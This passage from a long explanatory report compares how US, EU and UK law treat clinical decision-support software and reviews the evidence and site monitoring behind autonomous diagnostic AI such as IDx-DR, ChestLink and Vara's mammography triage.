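Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, even if a radiologist can easily check it. The FDA also counts repeated measurements as a pattern, such as the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, whereas a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information. The agency accepts that the two lie on a continuum. In its examples, software that suggests follow-up for a lung patient based on average daily steps can be exempt, while software that monitors hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of decline is a device.

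The exemption therefore depends more on the kind of data than on how much harm an error could do. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer using a database of clinical studies, and a bad choice of drug could do serious harm. Under the statute, however, software that meets the legal test for class III remains a device, and the health secretary can bring a function back under regulation after finding it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

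The third criterion covers only advice to professionals, which the FDA interprets to include nurses, pharmacists and technologists. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device. An app that tells people at home whether their chest pain is an emergency does not qualify for this exemption, even if it shows all its sources.

### When there is only one recommendation

The FDA takes the third criterion to mean that software may inform or influence a professional's judgement but may not replace or direct it. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, but a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not. This is a problem when only one option makes sense, because a manufacturer could then meet the criterion only by adding worse options.

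The 2026 guidance deals with this through enforcement discretion. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), written about the 6 January version, describes this policy as a softer stance within the same overall approach. The FDA kept the policy in the replacement version of 29 January. The software is still legally a device, and because the guidance is not binding, even on the FDA, the agency could later decide to enforce the rules.

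One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as referral to a spine surgeon. The same program would remain under FDA oversight if used for back pain after an injury, because those patients may need immediate treatment. The antibiotic example is surprising, since doctors can often choose between several suitable drugs. A manufacturer that relies on enforcement discretion makes the first judgement about whether only one option is appropriate, without submitting the product for review.

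### Four kinds of information

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that manufacturers give clinicians four kinds of information:

1. The intended use, including who should use the software and for which patients.
2. The inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be.
3. A plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This covers the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, including any groups in which performance was untested or varied widely.
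4. Relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input.

The first three can go in the labelling, which a clinician might read only once or not at all. The fourth has to come with the output. In the lung example, the software would show the patient's average steps over time beside those of similar people in its database and flag days with missing data. A doctor could then see that an apparent decline came from a week when the patient left the step counter at home.

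The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. If a program follows the guideline's rules, that match is the reason for its recommendation. A neural network could display the same comparison without the comparison explaining its score. The FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable approaches and does not ask for a description of the network's internal calculations.

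The fourth criterion concerns whether the manufacturer intends to make the clinician's review possible. It does not require clinicians to review anything. Software does not become a device because an oncologist always takes the first drug on its list without opening the studies. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

### The same risk score over two periods

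Urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers that the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis. It illustrates this with software that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. The agency does not go through the example criterion by criterion, but its reasoning can be reconstructed from the rest of the guidance:

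| Criterion | Risk of a future event | Risk in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met, because the inputs are separate measurements | Met, for the same reason |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommendation to a professional | One specific output, but eligible for enforcement discretion | One specific output, and ineligible because criterion 4 fails |
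| 4. Reviewable basis | Met if the manufacturer supplies the four kinds of information | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
| Result | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The FDA regulates it as a device |

The two versions could use the same inputs and show the clinician the same explanation, but the FDA treats them differently because one leaves less time for review. This makes sense, because the regulator should check the software when the clinician cannot.

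The FDA does not say where the boundary lies between 24 hours and the distant future, and its other examples narrow the gap only a little. It would not regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It would regulate software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, but it gives no time period for that prediction. The developer of a 30-day risk score would have to base its argument on how quickly doctors need to act on the score.

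Urgency is also an imperfect measure of how much time a clinician has. A GP may have ten minutes with a patient who has a high long-term risk and other problems to discuss. The decision about a statin can wait for another visit, but the review may never happen. In the FDA's examples, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training", and a manufacturer can write that into its product's intended use without knowing how the clinic staffs its appointments.

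### What changed from 2022

Both versions of the cardiovascular score would have been devices under the 2022 guidance. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a transcript of that guidance, shows that the FDA then counted any risk score or probability for a specific disease as a specific output, which failed the third criterion. Even a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease failed that criterion.

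The FDA's 2022 reading relied on automation bias, reasoning that people are more likely to accept a single answer than one item on a list, and less likely to look for other information. The current guidance keeps the argument that urgency increases the bias but drops the argument about single answers. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), a senator had asked the agency what evidence it had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. These were fair questions, since the 2022 reading regulated many products based on a psychological claim. Whether that claim is true still has to be tested in experiments on clinicians.

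The FDA also changed how it treats urgency. In its 2022 guidance, a time-critical use failed both the third and fourth criteria, while the current text discusses urgency under the fourth. However, an alarm for sepsis or stroke still fails "Criterion 3 or 4", partly because it supports urgent decisions, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current text. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the new treatment of the third criterion "a bit confusing". Both versions state that a specific output fails the third criterion, but the new one then describes specific outputs that the FDA will not act against.

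The agency now asks for somewhat less explanation, too. In 2022 it wanted a summary of the software's logic or methods. It now wants a summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, which "could include" the logic or methods. It also warns against information overload and advises manufacturers to put the facts most relevant to the decision first. A short summary may be more useful to a busy clinician, but it gives clinicians less to check when they doubt the software's advice.

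### Rule 11 in Europe

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most software by the decision it informs and the harm that decision could cause. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I, and its manufacturer can generally certify it without a notified body.

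The long-term cardiovascular score that the FDA would leave unregulated is at least class IIa in Europe because a doctor uses it to decide on treatment, so it needs a notified body's approval. The 24-hour version would probably be in class IIb or III. Read literally, Rule 11 would put much software in class III, since almost any medical decision could lead to a death in some circumstances. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance makes the rule more workable by tying the classes to the Forum's risk table.

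Under Rule 11, a device's class does not depend on whether a clinician reviews its output. A "normal" tag that a radiologist sees before reading the scan and a "normal" report that nobody checks inform the same decision and could cause the same harm, so the rule gives no reason to classify them differently. The notified body can still ask for different clinical evidence, because the manufacturer has to support each intended use. Any extra scrutiny of autonomy has to come from that assessment or from another law.

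### Interpreting, overriding and stopping

Under the other law, the AI Act, a medical device is high-risk if it is an AI system or has one as a safety component, and if device law also requires a notified body to assess it. Rule 11 puts most diagnostic software in class IIa or above, where this assessment is required, so most diagnostic AI will be high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the manufacturer for a medical device, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Deployers are those who use the system professionally, such as hospitals. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help explain the output. A manufacturer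 whose software produces heat maps must describe them, but the article does not require every manufacturer to add them.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
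- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

Article 14 ties oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. It does not require a clinician to approve every output, so it does not rule out autonomous triage. A screening programme might meet the requirement by auditing a sample of "normal" reports, monitoring the share of exams the software clears and switching the software off if something looks wrong. This would meet the requirement that people can stop the system more clearly than the requirement that they can override it, because no radiologist reads the exams it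 clears.

Article 14 gives the person in charge the ability to stop the software, but whether anyone would do so depends on spare reading capacity, which the manufacturer cannot design into the product. If a programme has cut its reading staff because software clears more than half of the exams, stopping the software would leave thousands of mammograms without a reader.

### When the European rules apply

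Medical device manufacturers do not have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 yet. The original deadline was 2 August 2027, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new one as 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which also contain the hospital's duties under Article 26. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

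The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of 8 July. The legislators justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national arrangements for assessing compliance. They also weakened a duty that already applied to hospitals. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development. Until Article 26 applies, EU law therefore sets a weaker requirement for training the person who reviews the output.

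The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A breast screening product certified in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from Articles 13 and 14 for years, although frequently updated software may lose the exemption sooner.

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The Commission would instead gain powers to write AI requirements into device law. Changes to the classification rules could also put some software in a lower class. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments supported a single framework for AI devices, while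 some wanted to add to the powers proposed for the Commission.

The proposal is not yet law. In May 2026, legislators agreed in separate negotiations on the AI Act to keep medical technologies under the high-risk requirements. MedTech Europe had wanted a sector-specific approach and would now pursue it through the device revision, according to its *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026). The July law also allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

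The revision has since moved faster than expected. In June, Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's text. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) reports that national governments announced their negotiating position on 8 December, including plans to streamline the rules for devices that use AI. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a common text. Until they do, manufacturers have to prepare for August 2028 without knowing whether Article 14 will apply to them.

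### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it seldom applies to medical devices. It covers decisions that a deployer makes using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most medical AI is high-risk because it is a regulated product, and Annex III does not list it. A woman whose mammogram was misread by software would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86. Systems that triage patients in emergency care are an exception because Annex III lists them.

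Even where the right to an explanation applies, the deployer has to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could tell a patient that the software gave her a low priority, that a nurse accepted it, and that her symptoms and vital signs were the main reasons. It would not have to explain how the software weighed them.

Data protection law may cover part of the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a decision made solely by automated means if it significantly affects them. A "normal" report with no human reader might qualify. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If courts applied the same reasoning to medicine, a risk score that doctors nearly always follow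 could count as an automated decision even though a doctor signs each final decision. The software's effect on decisions would then matter legally in a way it doesn't under Rule 11 or the US criteria. Courts may not extend the ruling this way, since a doctor usually has far more information about a patient than a lender has about a borrower.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives and do not include Rule 11. Software that allows a direct diagnosis is generally in class IIa, but much other decision support falls into class I, where the manufacturer certifies its own product. The cardiovascular risk score could therefore face less scrutiny in Great Britain than in the EU. The difference is smaller in practice because Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, and many manufacturers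 want to sell in both markets. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

Britain has no equivalent of Articles 13 and 14. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has been planning changes to the software rules for several years. In September 2025 it launched a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, whose recommendations for a new framework are due in 2026.

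British law on human review is clearest in data protection. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human had *meaningful* involvement in making it. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A radiologist who signs hundreds of "normal" reports without looking at the images might not count as meaningfully involved. The test is therefore closer to requiring effective override than a signature requirement would be, but it applies to the use of personal data and does not decide whether a device can be sold.

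### How much explanation the texts demand

| Legal text | What someone must provide | Account of the model's inner workings |
|---|---|---|
| US criterion 4, as the FDA reads it | The inputs, general approach, data, validation and relevant facts about the patient | Not required, though the FDA considers it helpful to see how the logic applied to the patient |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Evidence of safety and performance, and instructions for use | Not required |
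| AI Act, Article 13 | An output that deployers can interpret, and instructions covering accuracy and limits | Only a description of any explanation features, where applicable |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The means to interpret, disregard, override and stop | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | For the affected person, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required, and most medical devices are outside its scope |
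| British device rules | Evidence of safety and performance, and instructions for use | Not required |

These texts mainly require that someone can review the basis for the software's output and use that output. This is defensible because a validation study can show how often software is wrong even if nobody understands its calculations.

The law expects clinicians to override individual errors, but most of the information it guarantees them is about the product's general performance. Validation results help a doctor judge whether a tool suits a type of patient, such as women over 80 or people with kidney disease, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular output is wrong. For that, the doctor needs independent knowledge of the case or a reason from the software that can be checked against that knowledge.

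### The case against relying on the clinician

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that regulation relies too heavily on the clinician who receives an AI system's output. According to Price, some governance happens centrally, for instance at the FDA, and some happens in the hospital, but much is left to the individual provider in the room. Price considers providers poorly prepared for the job.

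Some faults are invisible in a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at one X-ray would be unlikely to discover this, but someone comparing results across hospitals could. Price also notes that developers disclosed the racial make-up of the data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. Without that information, clinicians cannot tell whether the software was tested on patients like their own.

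Time, training and automation bias make the clinician's review harder. Price told Michigan Law that, as far as researchers can tell, clinicians often aren't good at catching AI errors. Even with better training, software that can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check it cannot help a clinic that has none, a problem the interview also covers. A rule that always requires an expert reviewer therefore keeps the technology out of the places that need it most.

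Overriding the software also creates work and legal risk for the clinician. *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article (Toro-Tobon, 2026), describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when the software flags it as highly suspicious. Following the software could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer. The incentives favour the biopsy even when the doctor is probably right. None of the legal texts above removes that pressure, because a right to override does not protect a clinician whose override turns out to be wrong.

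In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to define exactly what the clinician should do. Checking a result for accuracy is a different task from explaining it kindly to a patient, and a clinician assigned to check accuracy needs time and training. In the long term, Price wants the FDA to have developers evaluate how software performs with minimal clinical oversight, as it might be used where expertise is scarce. Experts would audit random samples of its output once it was in use.

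### The case for keeping the clinician

Price concedes that clinicians will remain in the loop in many settings for a long time. One good reason is that the clinician may know something the software does not, such as a patient's fear of surgery, a symptom mentioned at the door or a test result from another hospital. Another is that a clinician can notice a wrong input, which better calculations by the model would not fix.

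An unreliable reviewer can still be useful. Suppose software is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000 and a doctor catches 30% of those errors, preventing 15 mistakes. If the doctor also rejects 1% of the 950 correct outputs and each rejection leads to an error, review adds nine or ten mistakes, so the net reduction is about five. If the doctor rejected 2% of the correct outputs, review would cause more mistakes than it prevented. Whether to keep the reviewer depends on how often the doctor catches errors and how often the doctor rejects correct outputs, and a law that only requires an opportunity for review does not establish either rate.

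Central monitoring also has to be working before it replaces the clinician's review. Price (2026) observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that problems such as worse performance for particular groups fall outside regular reporting. This is a further argument for central monitoring, but a hospital that removed clinicians too early would lose an unreliable check and have no working replacement.

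AMIA, the American association for health informatics, takes a position between the two. It calls meaningful human oversight integral to policy on healthcare AI, but says that having a person at the point of decision is not enough. It also wants people with relevant expertise involved in design, governance and learning from the system's use. That seems right for software that a regulator has examined, where the clinician is one safeguard among several. Price's criticism is most serious for the software that the US exemption covers. The FDA does not assess the accuracy of those products before they go on sale, because it assumes that clinicians can judge each recommendation. If the hospital does not test them either, the clinician's review may be the only check on them.

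## Systems authorised to act without a clinician, and the studies behind them

A few products issue results that no clinician checks. Three of them read images: IDx-DR looks for diabetic eye disease, ChestLink reports normal chest X-rays, and Vara's software reports normal mammograms. The bodies that authorised them accepted a different combination of accuracy studies, narrow intended use and monitoring after launch for each product, in place of case-by-case review.

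### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any change in vision, so doctors advise regular eye examinations, which many patients miss. IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic do the check itself. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and if the software detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should have another test in 12 months. The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018, and The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

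The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes people with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, and pregnant women, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly. These exclusions replace part of a clinician's judgement, because a specialist would want to examine such patients whatever the software found.

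Abràmoff and colleagues reported the pivotal trial in npj Digital Medicine in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after a short training course. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images to provide the reference standard.

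Both the software and the reading centre produced a usable result for 819 people. The reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of these cases, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the other 621 people, a specificity of 89.5%. After adjusting for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Both exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, although the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to about 82%.

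The trial's main strength is that it tested the use the FDA later permitted, with ordinary clinic staff operating the camera and nobody correcting the output. It did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

An eye specialist sees every patient with a positive result and can overrule it. Nobody reviews the negative results, and 25 of the 581 in the trial (about 4%) were wrong. The repeat test after 12 months is a reasonable substitute for override because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, but it protects only patients who come back.

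### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, announced a class IIb CE mark for ChestLink in 2022. The software may issue a final report on a chest X-ray if it classifies the image as showing no abnormality with high confidence. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. ChestLink's task is broader than that of IDx-DR, whose negative result rules out one disease, because a normal chest report implies that the patient has no visible tumour, pneumonia, collapsed lung or broken rib.

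Oxipit said that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision at pilot sites and made no "clinically relevant" errors. The error count depends on who judged relevance and how. Plesner and colleagues tested the software more openly in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), a retrospective study of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists set the reference standard and judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal.

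ChestLink would have cleared 130 X-rays, ten of which were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. Its sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, against 72% for the original hospital reports. But its negative predictive value was only 92%, because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays. It would have cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, sparing radiologists about 8% of the total. In primary care, where most chest X-rays are normal, the same operating point should clear more X-rays, and a smaller share of those cleared should be abnormal.

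Oxipit advised hospitals to audit the software on past X-rays, then run it under supervision, and finally let it report alone. This is a form of staged authorisation, in which full human review is relaxed as performance data accumulate. Utah's prescribing pilot uses a similar sequence. Once the supervised stage ends, the remaining check is the doctor who ordered the X-ray. A GP who hears crackles in a patient's lungs can question a normal report and ask a radiologist to look. A screening programme has no such doctor, because the women who attend usually have no symptoms.

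### Vara's two certificates

According to Vara (2025), its software received a CE certificate on 15 October 2025 to replace one of the two radiologists as an independent second reader, for both screening and diagnostic work.

The certificate for autonomous triage followed in September 2026. At least one radiologist must still read every exam that the software does not clear. The permission covers only organised population screening and excludes women with symptoms and all diagnostic work, The Next Web reports. The device is in class IIb, as is ChestLink.

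National guidelines may still rule out the new mode. During PRAIM, a binding guideline required two radiologists to read every exam in Germany's programme, where Vara does most of its work. Vara does not expect programmes to switch immediately, but says guideline committees can now consider the certificate.

Vara has not named its notified body, and outsiders cannot check what persuaded that body. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions on new devices, but EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. Hospitals considering ChestLink or Vara therefore have to rely on published studies and whatever the companies will show them.

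### The objection to PRAIM

Vara cites PRAIM in support of both certificates. Accounts of the study's size differ because the Nature Medicine paper gives two numbers. The 12 sites screened 463,094 women. Eisemann and colleagues excluded 666 with missing outcomes and 610 whose screening was cancelled, which left 461,818 for analysis. The Next Web wrongly reported that the 461,818 figure was not in the paper.

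A more serious problem is that PRAIM tested AI-supported reading by two radiologists, and the software did not replace either radiologist's reading. The Next Web makes this objection to the autonomous triage certificate, and it applies to the 2025 certificate too. The product has also changed. Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, which ended in February 2023.

PRAIM is still relevant despite this objection, because radiologists read all 262,055 exams that the software tagged as normal and the study reports how many cancers they found. A trial in which nobody read those exams would have taken years to show how many cancers were among them. The notified body may also have seen monitoring data that Vara has not published.

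### Counting the cancers that software clears

Systems with similarly high negative predictive values can miss very different numbers of cancers. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 600 have cancer. The software clears 50,000 women, six of whom have cancer, so its negative predictive value is 49,994 out of 50,000, or 99.988%.

A program that clears 50,000 women and misses 6 cancers has a negative predictive value of 99.99%. One that cleared 50,000 women from the same population at random would miss about 300 cancers, 50 times as many, and still have a negative predictive value of 99.4%. The share of all cancers that the software cleared (1% for the first program) and the number missed per 10,000 cleared exams (1.2) are more informative.

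A screening programme also needs to know how many of the six cancers a radiologist would have found. Ordinary double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8% in the MASAI trial, so it would miss about 157 of the 600 cancers. If radiologists would also have missed all six, leaving the exams unread does no harm.

PRAIM gives an estimate of this number. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the exams tagged normal, or 1.7 per 10,000. The two study groups differed, however:

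| Exams the software classed as normal | At least one reader used Vara's viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 exams | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists discussed and recalled these women about equally often in both groups, but found fewer cancers when at least one radiologist used the viewer. This would be expected if the "normal" tag made them less attentive to subtle signs. However, the numbers are small, the difference is only slightly larger than chance could easily explain, and radiologists chose which exams to read in the viewer. Even so, the group without the viewer better shows what radiologists find unprompted, and its results suggest that autonomous triage would miss more cancers than the figure of 20 implies.

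At these two rates, a programme that left 57% of exams unread would miss between 7 and 13 cancers per 100,000 women that radiologists would have caught. The fair comparison is with a programme that uses the same AI support but has radiologists read every exam. PRAIM's AI group found an extra 100 cancers per 100,000, but much of that gain came from the safety net, which a programme can use without leaving any exams unread.

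On that comparison, the benefits of autonomous triage are less work and fewer false alarms. Eisemann and colleagues' model predicts 32.6 recalls per 1,000 women if nobody reads the tagged exams and 37.4 if radiologists do, so nearly 500 women per 100,000 would avoid a recall. Few of those recalls find cancer. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose exams had the tag and found 20 cancers. A programme with enough radiologists might still have them read the tagged exams to find the extra cancers, but one that cannot read its mammograms on time might reasonably choose autonomous triage.

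### Prospective trials of screening

A Spanish trial called AITIC came closer to testing autonomous triage. It used ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara in the Córdoba screening programme. The company's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* reports that all 31,301 women's exams went through both standard double reading and an AI-based process. In the AI-based process, exams that Transpara rated low-risk needed no radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

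The AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the abstract published by the Institut national du cancer. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, and the trial did not show that this increase was within its acceptable limit. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammography. Neither detection nor recalls changed much with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the positive predictive value held steady, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones.

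PRAIM's model had predicted fewer recalls from a similar arrangement. The difference shows that results from one product and programme may not carry over to another. Every woman in AITIC also still had standard double reading, a safeguard that real autonomous triage lacks.

MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, is the strongest of these studies. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results at that point. Its software, also Transpara, scored each exam from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. MASAI therefore supports removing the second reader from most exams, but it didn't test removing both, because a radiologist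 read every exam.

AusDoc's headline overstates the result, since the confidence interval for interval cancers also included a possible increase. More encouragingly, Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group than in the control group (75 against 89), and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38 against 48). They did not test whether chance could explain these differences. If AI had mainly found harmless cancers, we would not expect fewer dangerous ones to appear later, so the pattern is worth checking in other trials.

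ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study that Eisemann and colleagues discuss, compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists on the same exams. The AI had the role that Vara's 2025 certificate permits, but the software came from another company.

| Study | Comparison | Radiologists reading low-risk exams in the AI process | Cancers detected | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Two | 17.6% more | No clear change |
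| ScreenTrustCAD | Same exams, both methods | One | 4% more | 4% fewer |
| MASAI | Randomised | One | 29% more | Specificity unchanged |
| AITIC | Same exams, both methods | None | 15.2% more | 14.8% more |

None of these studies randomised women to screening in which some exams went unread. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

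### Monitoring a site instead of reviewing a case

Vara attributes its autonomous triage certificate largely to its Autonomous-Triage Monitoring system (ATMON). ATMON sets and monitors the operating point at each site, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. It also tracks changes in mammography machines, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If a signal moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists.

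Monitoring guards against shifts in data like the one seen at Google's British test sites. For example, a new machine might produce slightly smoother images and cause the software to clear more exams. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, enough for a rise in the share of exams cleared from 57% to 65% to stand out within weeks.

Missed cancers are much harder to see. A typical PRAIM site found about 250 cancers in 20 months. If a fault caused the software to clear ten women whose cancers radiologists would have found, the total would fall to 240. Chance alone commonly moves such a count by about 16 in either direction, so the detection rate would probably stay within any sensible limits. The ten cancers might be found only when the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening.

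ATMON is therefore a different safeguard from case review. A radiologist who notices that the software has misread a mammogram can override it and protect that woman, whereas ATMON protects women screened after a problem becomes visible. It would miss a type of unusual tumour that the software overlooks once a month at every site, because no site's performance would change. Vara's announcement does not give the limits, how long a signal must stay outside them, or whether radiologists would reread exams cleared before the alarm. A programme should ask about all three before relying on the system.

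Vara's comparison of autonomous triage to an autopilot is too generous, because no one checks a mammogram once the system has cleared it, and an error can take two years to discover. An autopilot handles the long, stable part of a flight and pilots take over for take-off and landing, but the pilots stay in the cockpit throughout and usually find out within minutes if something is wrong.

A programme could combine the two safeguards by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared exams. In the invented example above, the software missed 1.2 cancers per 10,000 cleared exams, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain no missed cancers. Checking the miss rate this way would take tens of thousands of readings and use up much of the time saved. Linking the cleared exams to cancer registries would cost less but take longer. According to MedTech Dive, Vara says ATMON helped it meet the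 AI Act's requirement for human oversight, although that requirement does not yet apply to medical devices.

### How many authorised devices have trials behind them

IDx-DR was tested in a prospective trial of its permitted use, which is unusual among authorised AI devices. Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and searched for related trials and publications. The search linked only 34 of the devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

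The count probably misses some evidence, because a trial's registration may not name the product and companies sometimes register trials outside the United States. Some devices also do not need a trial of patient outcomes. The maker of software that sharpens MRI scans, for example, can show that the images are accurate without following patients for years. Lunde nevertheless identifies a real weakness. A company that can obtain 510(k) clearance without an expensive trial has little commercial reason to run one.

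*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) found 8,532 AI trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry by the end of April 2026. Few concern products on sale, perhaps partly because academic or other non-profit institutions sponsored 83% of the trials. About 38% were retrospective validations, and in another 21% the software ran silently without affecting care. Only 30.5% were randomised.

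Rokach used language models to sort the trials into four levels of autonomy:

1. The software observes silently.
2. It advises a clinician.
3. It is built into the clinical workflow, for instance by sending alerts or setting priorities.
4. It can change treatment without a clinician reviewing each decision.

About 2% of the trials (184) were at level 4, and 68% of those concerned automatic control of blood glucose. Most of the others involved anaesthesia, breathing support, blood pressure drugs or nerve stimulation. In one trial, software controls the dose of anaesthetic during surgery, while experienced anaesthetists control it in the comparison group.

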